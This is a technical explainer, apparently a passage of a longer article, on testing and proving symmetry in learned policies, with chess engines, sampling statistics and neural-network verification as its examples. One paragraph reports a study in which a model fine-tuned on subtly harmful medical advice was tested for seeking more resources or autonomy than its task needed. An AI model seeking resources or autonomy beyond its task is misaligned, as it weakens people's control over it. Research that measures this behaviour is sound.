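Let p be the share of states whose orbits contain a violation. The probability that n independent states show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of states needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Share of states with a violation | States needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.09%, as in the Leela test | 3,328 |

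*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula in reverse to bound the failure rate after a test with no failures. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A test that finds no violations in 300 states is therefore still consistent with a true rate of about 1%. A test of that size has a 76% chance of missing a violation as rare as Leela's. A guided search can find rare failures with fewer queries, but it does not estimate how common they are.

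Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that such a bound holds only if the trials are roughly independent and their inputs resemble those in deployment. Showing an improvement takes more evidence than bounding a rate. A tester needs 458 trials with no failures to shift the odds tenfold towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%.

Symmetry tests most often go wrong by treating related comparisons as independent. Applying seven transformations to each of 300 states gives 2,100 comparisons, and counting them all as independent would lower the upper bound from 1% to 0.14%. But the seven comparisons for each state share that state and its original answer, so the tester has 300 observations. States from the same rollout are also related, so the tester can take one state per rollout or treat each rollout as a single observation.

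The same problem affects error bars. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing language models, standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Kaplan's test used six wordings of each question and computed confidence intervals by resampling whole questions 10,000 times, which keeps the answers to each question together. A symmetry test can resample whole orbits or rollouts in the same way.

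### Comparing two policies

To compare two policies, the tester should give both the same states and transformations and analyse the difference for each orbit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired approach for language models. Suppose policy A violates the symmetry in 60 of 400 orbits and policy B in 44. In 36 orbits both fail, so A alone fails in 24 and B alone in 8. The difference is 4 percentage points either way, but its precision depends on the analysis:

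| Analysis | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the two results as unrelated | 2.4 | −0.7 to 8.7 |
| Paired by orbit | 1.4 | 1.3 to 6.7 |

Only the paired analysis shows that B is more symmetric. It leaves out the 36 failures that both policies share, which are no evidence of which policy is better.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two policies are equally symmetric, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Kaplan therefore reports the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or 3.9 points in the paired example. Halving that difference takes four times as many orbits.

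### Setting the pass threshold

Before the test, the tester has to decide how large an error counts as a violation, how many violations to allow, and how many states to draw. The error threshold should lie above the noise floor and below the size at which an error starts to matter. If a gripper's noise floor is 1 millimetre and it can be 8 millimetres off before it drops an object, a threshold of 5 millimetres is reasonable.

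Allowing no violations at all is wasteful. Each plan below passes a policy with a true violation rate of 1% less than 5% of the time, but they treat a good policy very differently:

| Violations allowed | States | Chance that a policy with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The tester must choose one plan and keep to it. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying reinforcement-learning policies, suggests saving effort by adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. Stopping early to fail a policy doesn't raise the chance of passing a bad one, but adding states until the policy passes does. If the tester tries the first plan, then the second and then the third, stopping at the first pass, a policy with a true rate of 1% passes 9.3% of the time instead of 5%. A plan with several chances to pass needs stricter limits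 at each one.

For an average error or a difference in return, the tester can set a margin in advance and pass the policy only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. Choosing the margin afterwards makes passing much easier. Kaplan acknowledges that the ±5-point margin in the language-model study was a planning figure and was not fixed before the measurements.

### What to report

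A bare percentage is not enough. As *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out, a reported 0% without a denominator or rounding rule may not mean zero events. Two violations in 500 states also round to 0%. A report on a symmetry test should give:

- the group, how it acts on each part of the input and on the action, and how the tester checked that the task has the symmetry;
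- the source of the states, the number of independent orbits or rollouts, and the reasons for excluding any states;
- the transformations, or the distribution from which the tester drew them;
- the error measure, the violation threshold, the noise floor, and whether the tester set the threshold in advance;
- the counts of violations, passes and missing answers, with a confidence interval;
- the policy's version and settings, including how it samples its actions.

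A model's settings can greatly change a test's result. Kaplan fine-tuned a language model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would seek more resources or autonomy than its task needed. With step-by-step reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. A symmetry test of a reasoning model should likewise cover every setting its users will have.

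The report should include the largest error as well as the average and a high percentile. Patel labels the largest error a "sampled maximum" because a rotation outside the 1,000 tested could produce a larger one.

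## Finding violations without knowing the right action

A random sample can miss rare violations, and testers cannot spot bad decisions by eye when a policy plays or steers better than they do. In software engineering, a *test oracle* is whatever decides if an output is correct. A multiplication table is an oracle for a pocket calculator, but nobody has one for the moves of a chess engine that beats every human player, or for the torque at each joint of a walking robot.

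Metamorphic testing, described earlier, avoids the need for an oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in 1998, and it entered the international software-testing standards in 2022, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NOETHER*, recount. A metamorphic relation for a program P is a rule of the form

r_in(x, y) ⟹ r_out(P(x), P(y)).

If two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must be related in a corresponding way. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program P that computes factorials. If y = x + 1, then P(y) must equal (x + 1) × P(x). A tester can check this for x = 50 without knowing 50! or 51!.

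Equivariance has the same form. The input relation is y = gx, and the output relation is π(y) = gπ(x), or ‖π(y) − gπ(x)‖ ≤ τ if the tester allows an error of τ. Each transformation g gives its own relation. Applying g repeatedly produces a chain of test inputs, which Gross and colleagues describe for metamorphic testing in general. If g is a quarter turn, the chain includes all four rotations of x. Errors can add up along the chain, so a half turn may be off by 2τ even if each quarter turn is within τ. A tester who needs a limit for half turns should test them directly.

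Li and colleagues regard finding good relations as the main obstacle to the method. They cite an experiment in which existing relations for classifiers detected only 14.8% of 709 deliberately planted faults. When a symmetry group is known, some relations follow directly from it.

Comparing values across symmetric versions of a state gives stronger evidence of a violation than comparing actions, because all versions have the same optimal value, while actions that don't match may be equally good.

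### Leela Chess Zero

Fluri and colleagues applied this reasoning to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The search explores possible continuations and estimates the outcome for the player to move, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers let Leela search 400 nodes (positions in the tree) per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play, and switched off parallel computation so that randomness could not cause the differences they found.

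Rotating a chess position usually changes the game, because pawns advance in only one direction and castling requires the king and rook to be on their original squares. All other pieces move the same way in every direction. If a position has no pawns or castling rights, its four rotations and their mirror images therefore all have the same value.

The 200,000 artificial positions mentioned earlier meet these conditions, and both sides have the same four pieces. Leela's evaluations of different versions of the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. If the estimated chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.5 means the estimated chance of winning differs by 25 percentage points.

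Three other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games:

- *Position mirroring* swaps the two players. White gets Black's pieces and the reverse, and the other side is to move. This works for any position, because pawns and castling rights swap too.
- *Forced moves* are positions with only one legal move. Playing it cannot change the expected outcome, so the evaluations before and after must agree once the tester allows for the change of player.
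- *Recommended moves* are Leela's own choices. If the choice is the best move, playing it should hardly change the evaluation.

| Check | Differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

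Leela failed on rotations and reflections about 50 times as often as on mirroring, but the two rates are hard to compare. The rotated positions were artificial, and each had eight versions on which Leela's outputs could differ, instead of two. Leela's network also receives the board from the side of the player to move, so mirroring, which swaps the players, gives it almost the same input, and that symmetry holds largely by design.

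Some of the failures would lose games. In one position from a master game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put the chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

More search reduces the failures slowly. On the recommended-move check, increasing search eightfold, to 3,200 nodes, cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. Failures above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%. The relationship between search and failures was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If that trend continued, cutting those failures tenfold would take nearly 80 times as much search.

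### Searching for the worst cases

Random sampling spends most of its effort on positions that Leela handles well. Fluri and colleagues therefore also used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new test positions from those with the largest violations. It needs only the engine's outputs, not access to the network, and works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random positions. Score each by the difference between Leela's evaluation of it and of the same board after a half turn.
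2. Choose parents by tournament, so that positions with larger differences are more likely to win a place.
3. Pair the parents and exchange some of their pieces. If both players have a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, the boards can trade the knights for the bishops.
4. Change each new position slightly at random, for example by moving a piece, turning the board or changing whose move it is.
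5. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then start again with new random positions until the total reaches 50,000.

With 1,600 search nodes per evaluation, the results were:

| Difference in evaluation | Random sampling | Genetic algorithm, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

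Fluri and colleagues summarise this as up to nine times more failures, which matches the first run's rate of 0.09% for differences above 0.75. The ratio is imprecise, because 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only about five. The genetic algorithm found fewer small failures than random sampling. Since new positions inherit pieces from their parents, many of the large failures may be variations on a few boards. A tester should check how similar they are before counting them as separate faults.

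A tester could search for failures of a robot policy in the same way, by evolving starting states and scoring them by equivariance error. If rollouts are practical, the difference in return between a state and its symmetric counterpart is a better score, because it ignores cases where the policy chooses different but equally good actions. The tester also has to restrict the search to states that can occur, or it will drift towards impossible ones.

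Testers who have access to a network's internals can search more directly. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues rephrased one fact in each of 500 human-rights cases and checked whether a legal classifier changed its verdict. When they chose the fact at random, the verdict changed only in cases that were already close to 50–50. They then rephrased the fact that the network's final attention layer weighted most heavily. This reversed half of the "no violation" verdicts but only 7% of the "violation" verdicts.

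### The dispute over Stockfish

Two groups of researchers disagree about what such violations mean for Stockfish, the most widely used chess engine. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023) tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions at a search depth of 10 plies (five moves by each side). They found non-negligible deviations for every relation they tried, including left-right reflection and swapping the players.

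Two evaluations, x and y, counted as a violation only if they differed by more than a set number of centipawns and by more than a set proportion, |x − y|/(|x| + |y|). Evaluations of 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns both mean an easy win, and their proportional difference is about 0.05. Evaluations of 50 and 150 are also 100 centipawns apart, but they mean a slight edge and a comfortable one, and their proportional difference is 0.5.

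Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the experiment under the original conditions and got similar results. When they swapped the players, about 31% of positions violated the relation at a strict setting (10 centipawns and 0.05) and 10% at a loose one (100 centipawns and 0.5). But they objected to the original conditions, because the data included randomly generated positions and four titled players told them that a search depth of 10 is too shallow for any use.

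On the original positions, deeper search raised the violation rate for swapped players by an average of 6.9 percentage points across the settings. But on the subset from real games, going from depth 10 to depth 20 lowered the rate by 7.7 points. Martin and colleagues then tested 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess. At depth 20, left-right reflection produced violations in 3.4% of them on average, and in almost none once the tolerance exceeded 30 centipawns.

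A violation can also appear and then disappear as the search deepens. In a position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at depth 20. After the players swapped, it gave the same side an advantage of 2.17 pawns. The two evaluations agreed within a medium tolerance at every depth from 12 to 19, and again from 25 to 30. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, each had a depth beyond which no more violations appeared, though each search ran for only 15 minutes.

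Martin and colleagues traced the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves. Mirroring the board doesn't mirror this order, and the order affects which lines the engine explores. They modified Stockfish to consider the moves of both boards in matching order. At depth 10, this removed 95% of the differences on random positions and 64% on Lichess positions. At depth 20, it removed only about 10% and 5% respectively, although about half shrank to less than 0.4 pawns. Many of the largest differences came from positions where the engine found a forced checkmate on one board but not on the other.

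They call the asymmetry "a feature, not a bug", because enforcing a matching order would slow the engine down without making it play better. The two groups therefore agree that Stockfish at depth 10 is asymmetric but disagree about whether this is a fault. Méndez and colleagues show that a shallow search gives unreliable evaluations, which matters to anyone who uses one, while Martin and colleagues show that such violations are weak evidence about a deep search on ordinary positions.

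Fluri and colleagues' Stockfish results also suggest that the violation rate depends on the search budget. When they used Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation and searched 81,000 nodes, rotations and reflections changed the result by more than 0.05 in 25.9% of positions. With 4.1 million nodes, the rate was 3.7%. A tester should treat the search budget as part of the policy and test with the budget users will have.

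### Telling bugs from unavoidable failures

A policy may fail because the task is impossible from its starting state. If a car starts one metre from a wall and is driving towards it at full speed, it will crash under any policy. *Debugging a Policy* therefore counts a state as a bug only if some other policy would do better from there. Checking this directly can be as hard as finding the best plan.

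Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, avoid that calculation by comparing each state with an easier one, which they call a relaxation. Suppose state t is at least as easy as state s, so V\*(t) ≥ V\*(s), where V\* is the best achievable value. Write V_π for the value that the tested policy π achieves. If the policy does worse in t than in s, then

V_π(t) < V_π(s) ≤ V\*(s) ≤ V\*(t).

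The policy falls short of the best achievable value in t, so t is a bug. Suppose a car gets past a post and a parked van in 90% of runs, but past the post alone in only 70%. Some policy could succeed at least 90% of the time without the van, so some of the tested policy's failures are avoidable. The tester doesn't need to know what the better policy would do.

Eniser and colleagues tried this on three Atari-like games, using hand-written relaxations that made obstacles easier to avoid. They generated the test states by fuzzing, or automatically producing many varied inputs. The method identified avoidable failures, which they say had not been possible before.

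If g is a symmetry, the states s and gs are equally easy, so each is a relaxation of the other. If a policy's expected returns from the two states differ, the policy has a bug at the state with the lower return.

*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut et al., 2023) uses simulation relations to generate the relaxations automatically for planning tasks with known rules. State t simulates state s if the agent can match every step it could take from s with a step from t that is at least as good, all the way to the goal. For example, a delivery truck with 20 litres of fuel simulates the same truck with 10 litres. If the policy finishes the delivery in 12 steps with 10 litres, then 12 steps must be enough with 20 litres, so the policy has a bug if it takes 15 steps with the fuller tank.

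They built two kinds of oracle from this idea. One changes the state under test into a harder state and checks whether the policy does better there. The other stores the cost of the best plan found so far for each state and uses it as an upper limit for every state at least as easy. These oracles found bugs much faster than oracles that search for a better plan, and combining the two approaches nearly always worked best. Like all oracles of this type, they give only sufficient criteria for a bug, as *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann) defines the term, so a state they do not flag may still be a bug.

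### Symmetries and weaker expectations

Testers use the term "metamorphic relation" for exact symmetries and for rough expectations alike, so a count of violations means little without the relation behind it:

| Relation | Type | What a violation proves |
|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting a chess position without pawns or castling | Symmetry | At least one evaluation is wrong |
| Swapping the players | Symmetry | At least one evaluation is wrong |
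| Playing a forced move | Exact, but not a symmetry | At least one evaluation is wrong |
| Playing the recommended move | Holds only if the move is the best one | An evaluation or the move is wrong |
| Making a state easier | Exact inequality, if the state really is easier | The policy could do better in the easier state |
| Replacing a chess piece with a better one | Inequality with exceptions | Probably an error |
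| Doubling gravity in a landing task | Expectation about behaviour | Nothing without a further check |

Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish with the better-piece relation. A queen can make every move that a rook can, so replacing a rook with a queen rarely makes a position worse. It can do so by causing stalemate, a draw in which the opponent has no legal move but is not in check. When Martin and colleagues repeated the test, this relation produced very few violations. An inequality rules out changes in only one direction, so it catches fewer errors than a symmetry does.

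The gravity example comes from Gross and colleagues, who suggest that a simulated spaceship should use more thrust when gravity doubles. This is reasonable for a whole landing but can fail for a single decision, because high above the ground the best action may be to leave the engine off whether or not gravity has doubled.

### Choosing relations and running them

Tappler and colleagues developed a method that can use a relation even if it is not an exact symmetry, because they test whether enforcing it increases the policy's reward. They first extract simple rules from a trained policy's behaviour. In a Pac-Man level, one rule was to avoid going north if there was a wall and no food in that direction. They then rotate the rule in 90-degree steps to get versions for east, south and west, and force the policy to obey all four. If the average reward rises significantly, the policy had learned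 the right behaviour in one direction but not in all the others.

They tested policies in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, where the relations included swapping left and right lane changes. They compared the turned or swapped rules with random rules of similar length and number:

| Tasks | Related rule sets that raised the reward | Random rule sets that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man levels | 8% to 16% | 0% to 4% |
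| Driving tasks | 5% to 16% | 0% to 24% |

The Pac-Man results are good evidence that the policies had failed to carry over what they had learned. The driving results are weaker evidence. In three of the five tasks, random rules raised the reward more often than related ones. One of these policies earned 48 points alone and 194 under the best combination of rules, so it had many faults unrelated to symmetry. Some useless rules also pass the 0.05 significance threshold by chance.

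If a tester has many relations and little time, an algorithm can learn which ones to try. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) uses a contextual bandit, which learns from experience which option gives the most reward in a given situation. For each test case, the bandit receives a description of the input and picks a relation. A second bandit sets the relation's details, such as the angle of a rotation. A violation counts as a reward, and both bandits update their choices. They occasionally try other relations in case the program changes.

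Suppose three relations reveal violations in 1%, 2% and 12% of tests. Choosing among them at random finds about 50 violations in 1,000 tests. A bandit that has learned to pick the best one, but still chooses at random a tenth of the time, finds about 113. Spieker and Gotlieb found that their bandit method efficiently identified weaknesses in image classifiers and object detectors. They also used it to look for the smallest changes that cause a fault, such as the smallest rotation. They did not test it on policies that control an agent.

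Gimitest, a tool by Gross and colleagues, helps run such tests on one or several agents. It intercepts the calls that most simulators use to start a run ("reset") and carry out an action ("step"). For a cart-pole test, the tester could write a reset that starts the second run from the mirrored state, then compare the logged actions after swapping left and right. The tool can also pass a simulator's code to GPT-4, which picks out parameters such as gravity and pole length and writes tests that vary them. These tests change the task instead of applying a symmetry to it, so the tester has to establish which version is easier before calling a drop in reward a bug.

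## Proving the property for all inputs

Sampling and search always leave some inputs untested, and some of those may violate the property. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) discusses this problem for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if those had been random, independent and free of failures, they would only have shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 2 in a million. A verifier instead treats the network as a system of equations and analyzes whole regions of inputs at once. For each region, it may prove that no input violates the property, find one that does, or stop without an answer.

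In *Permutation Invariance of Deep Neural Networks with ReLUs*, Mukhopadhyay, Madhukar and Srivas (2021) show that sampling can miss counterexamples. They trained small networks to mark the largest number in a list, then checked whether reordering the list reordered the outputs in the same way. In four of their tests, the property held for 100% of the sampled inputs. A verifier proved it for all inputs in two of those tests and found a counterexample in the other two.

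### Two linked copies

Trained networks are rarely exactly equivariant, so the property needs a tolerance M:

|g f(x) − f(gx)| ≤ M for every x in a box.

Here f is the network, the box sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the inequality must hold for every output. Most verifiers can only check statements about a single run of a network, but this inequality compares two runs. The standard solution is to build a larger network from two copies of f with the same weights. The first copy receives x and the second receives gx, so only x is free to vary.

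A constraint solver then looks for an x in the box at which some output differs by more than M. Any such x is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property for the whole box. Bound propagation is faster but less precise. Layer by layer, it computes a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. If the final range for g f(x) − f(gx) lies between −M and M, the property holds. If not, either the network violates the property or the ranges are too wide to prove it.

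Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs a hyperproperty. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how to fit such properties into existing verifiers. The method adds one small network that generates the linked inputs and another that turns the results into a single number, which is non-negative exactly when the property holds. Equivariance fits this scheme, though it is not among the paper's examples. The first added network outputs x and gx, and the second computes M minus the largest difference.

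A mirror, a reordering and a rotation of a vector by a fixed angle are all linear, so a single layer can compute the transformed input gx. Proving the property for every angle at once is harder, because the angle becomes a variable and the verifier has to bound products of the inputs with the angle's sine and cosine. Boetius and Leue prove that their encoding is exact but report no experiments.

### A case worked by hand

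Suppose a policy receives the lean x of a pole, between −1 and 1, and outputs a push

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−1.1x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The push is x when the pole leans right and 1.1x when it leans left, so it is 10% stronger on the left. Mirroring changes the sign of both the lean and the push. Symmetry therefore requires f(−x) = −f(x), which would make f an odd function, and the error to bound is f(x) + f(−x).

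The two copies contain four ReLUs. Each is either on (its input is positive) or off, which gives 16 combinations, but the linked inputs leave only two of them when x is not zero:

- If x is positive, the first copy outputs x and the second outputs −1.1x, so the sum is −0.1x.
- If x is negative, the first copy outputs 1.1x and the second outputs −x, so the sum is 0.1x.

Either way the sum is −0.1|x|, which lies between −0.1 and 0. This proves the property for M = 0.1. For M = 0.05 the property fails wherever |x| exceeds 0.5. At x = 0.6, for example, the two pushes are 0.60 and −0.66, and their sum is −0.06.

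Larger networks have too many combinations to list, so verifiers use ranges instead. The ranges are tighter when they preserve more of the link between the two copies. Each copy's output lies between −1.1 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives −2.2 to 2, which is far too wide because it includes cases where both copies receive a pole that leans left.

Linking the inputs narrows the range somewhat. A common method bounds each ReLU with straight lines. If z lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is at least 0, at least z, and at most (z + 1)/2. Bounding all four ReLUs this way while keeping the inputs linked gives a range of −1.1 to 1.

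Relational methods also track the difference between matching neurons in the two copies. Here ReLU(x) in the first copy matches ReLU(1.1x) in the second. Their inputs differ by d = −0.1x, so their outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d. Since d lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the output difference is at least (d − 0.1)/2 and at most (d + 0.1)/2. The inputs of the other matching pair differ by −d, so adding the bounds for the two pairs cancels d and leaves a range of −0.1 to 0.1. This proves the property for M = 0.1 without splitting into cases.

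| Method | Range for f(x) + f(−x) |
|---|---|
| Bound each copy separately | −2.2 to 2 |
| Link the inputs and enclose each ReLU between lines | −1.1 to 1 |
| Enclose the differences between matching neurons | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Split on the sign of x | −0.1 to 0 (exact) |

### What limits the size of the network

Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method that always gives an answer takes exponential time in the worst case. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations. Adding a second copy of the network doubles n, which squares this limit.

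In practice, solvers can skip most combinations. The Reluplex algorithm lets a trial solution break some of the ReLU equations temporarily, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after five failed repairs. The researchers found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to determine all the others.

Katz et al. applied the Reluplex algorithm to the 45 networks of an ACAS Xu prototype, each with 300 ReLUs. One proof, which took 5.4 hours, showed that one of the networks advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Proving another property took an average of 2.7 hours per network for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

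Each of these properties concerns a single run of a network, so a proof about aircraft on the left does not cover aircraft on the right. A mirror test would compare two runs and so need two copies of the network. In ACAS Xu, the two runs often need different networks, because the system has separate networks for different previous advisories and mirroring turns a previous "weak left" into "weak right".

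### A dedicated method for reordered inputs

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues designed a verifier specifically for permutations. Their networks have 3 to 10 inputs, the same number of outputs, and 21 to 280 neurons. The property is that shifting every input by one place, with the last moving to the front, shifts the outputs in the same way. A proof for this shift also covers repeated shifts, with a tolerance that grows at each step, but not other reorderings such as swapping two items.

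The method runs a forward pass through both copies together, computing for each layer a region that contains every pair of values the copies can take. To handle the ReLUs with little computation, it groups neurons whose inputs always have the same sign into *tie classes*, since these neurons switch on and off together. In the example above, ReLU(x) in one copy and ReLU(1.1x) in the other form a tie class, and the forward pass gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

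A backward pass starts from the acceptable outputs and computes a region in each layer whose points all lead to them. If the forward region lies inside this safe region at any layer, the property holds. Otherwise, the method tries to trace a point outside the safe region back to a real input. If it can't, the result is inconclusive.

The researchers compared their method with Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, running on two copies of the network:

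| Networks | Dedicated method | Marabou on two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 built by hand to have the property | 8 proved | 1 proved, 7 timed out |
| 40 tests of trained networks | 37 counterexamples, 3 inconclusive | 28 counterexamples, 2 proved, 10 timed out |

The dedicated method took at most 2.3 seconds on each hand-built network, while Marabou timed out at about 100 seconds on all but the smallest. However, the hand-built networks suit tie classes because their internal calculations are also symmetric. On trained networks, the dedicated method was much better at finding counterexamples than at proving the property. Together, the two verifiers settled all 40 tests. The property held in only two, and the dedicated method proved neither.

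Marabou's two proofs took 1.3 seconds each, but the network had only 21 neurons and the tolerances were 0.7 and 0.9. The outputs are meant to be 0 or 1, so even the stricter tolerance allows an output to change from 0.15 to 0.85.

### Splitting on differences between the copies

When ranges are too wide to settle a question, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into two smaller ones, bounds each, and repeats. Verifiers usually split on whether a single neuron is on or off. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead split on which of the two copies gives a neuron the larger input.

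They tested this on global robustness, the property that any two inputs within ε of each other must give outputs within δ of each other. On ACAS Xu networks with 305 neurons and a limit of seven minutes, an earlier tool that only computes bounds solved 42 of 230 problems. Splitting on differences solved 67 of the remaining problems, whereas splitting on single neurons solved only 9 or 12 of them. Over half of the 230 problems remained unsolved.

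The other problems involved image classifiers with up to 9,518 neurons, and each covered only a small neighbourhood of one image. Their time limits were as long as two hours. Bounding and splitting on differences together solved 319 of the 817 problems overall, but splitting on single neurons worked better in one of the four image benchmarks. The method is also incomplete, so some problems could stay unsolved however long it ran.

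Symmetry may be harder to verify than robustness. In a robustness check, the two copies of the network receive nearby inputs, so each neuron has similar values in both copies and the differences start small. In a symmetry check, the inputs are a state and its mirror image, which can be far apart, and the verifier would first have to match each neuron with a mirror-image partner, as in the hand-worked case. A trained network may not have such partners. The ACAS Xu networks are the largest controllers in these verification studies, and neither study that used them tested a symmetry.

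### Verifying decisions instead of scores

If a policy always takes its most likely action, a tester may only care whether the decision changes. Requiring decisions to match for every input is usually too strict because some actions are nearly tied. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require a match only when the network gives its choice a probability above a threshold κ. They acknowledge that a network whose confidence never exceeds κ passes automatically.

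They checked fairness by running two copies of each network in Marabou. Fairness here is an invariance property, since changing a person's gender, age or ethnicity should not change the network's decision. The networks had up to 50 neurons. For one that rated credit risk, the proofs for gender and age took 10 and 11 seconds with κ = 0.5. For one that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, a proof for ethnicity took almost three hours and needed κ = 0.999. The researchers also found a violation in which that network's confidence was 0.969.

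The method replaces softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, with an approximation made of straight segments. The resulting error in confidence is negligible for two outputs but can reach 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To certify a five-action policy for confidence above 0.95, a tester would therefore have to prove the property for confidence above about 0.62. A counterexample with a confidence between 0.62 and 0.95 would not settle whether the property holds above 0.95.

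### Proof by construction

Designers can avoid this search by making every layer of a network equivariant. For two such layers f₁ and f₂,

f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x)).

The same step works for any number of layers, so the proof doesn't get harder as the network grows. The result holds for every input and all weights the design allows.

The hand-worked policy becomes symmetric if its two hidden neurons share one weight w:

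f(x) = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx).

Changing the sign of x now swaps the values of the two neurons. Both neurons apply ReLU, so the values remain swapped, and the final subtraction turns the swap into a change of sign. The policy is therefore odd whatever value of w training produces. The mirror acts as a change of sign on the input and output, but as a swap on the neurons. A design that used sign changes throughout would fail, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z).

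The proof covers only the layers, and the surrounding software can still break the symmetry. Many systems subtract the average of the training data from each input. If that average is 0.02 and w = 1, the two pushes become x − 0.02 and −x − 0.02, and their sum is −0.04 instead of zero. Uneven limits on the motor commands would cause a similar error.

The proof also does not cover tie-breaking. When the pole is balanced and centred, software that picks the first of several equally likely actions will always push the same way. Rounding can decide near-ties just as arbitrarily.

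A two-copy proof can cover preprocessing and motor limits if the tester encodes them as extra layers. Rounding errors could still make the proof wrong, because solvers often use rounded arithmetic themselves. Katz and colleagues monitored and corrected the accumulated error in their solver, but they note that this does not guarantee a correct result.

### A safety proof that depended on symmetry

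Symmetry can also be a premise in proving other properties. *SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) presents a tool that checks whether a vehicle can follow a planned route without hitting obstacles. The route consists of straight segments, sometimes hundreds. For each segment, a verifier would normally compute a region containing every state the vehicle could reach, which is slow. If the vehicle moves the same way regardless of a segment's position and direction, one computation can be reused for all segments of equal length.

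This shortcut requires both the physics and the controller to be equivariant. One of the vehicles, a quadrotor drone, had a neural controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The controller received the difference between the drone's state and the planned one, so shifting both by the same amount did not change its commands. But Sibai and colleagues found that rotating the scene in the horizontal plane did not rotate the commands to match, so the tool could not merge segments that pointed in different directions.

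No training could have fixed this completely, because the controller had only eight fixed commands to choose from, but rotating a sideways push through every angle gives infinitely many different pushes.

The researchers patched the controller by adding one step before the network and one after it. The first step turns the scene so that the segment lies along a standard axis, and the second turns the network's command back. They proved that the patched controller is equivariant. The safety results therefore apply to the patched controller, which can issue commands outside the original eight.

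With the patch in place, they could compare the two symmetries on three routes:

| Segments in the route | No merging (minutes) | Merging by shifts only (minutes) | Merging by shifts and turns (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 11 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 458 | 132 | 16.7 | 14.0 |
| 520 | 73 | 5.3 | 8.1 |

Merging made verification much faster, but adding turns helped on only one route. A merged segment has to allow for the obstacles and starting states of all the segments it replaces. If the tool can't prove the merged segment safe as a result, it splits the segment and starts again.

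The tool does not check the symmetries its user declares, so a false one could make it report an unsafe route as safe. Sibai and colleagues checked theirs by hand from the equations of motion. For vehicles that exist only as a black-box simulator, they suggest checking by sampling, but a safety proof based on such a check is only as reliable as the sample.

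## Testing robot policies

The controllers that researchers have verified are tiny compared with current robot policies. GR00T N1.5, an open NVIDIA model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, has about 3 billion parameters, so testers must rely on sampled inputs and trial runs. A robot's input also mixes images, joint readings, forces and commands, each of which transforms differently.

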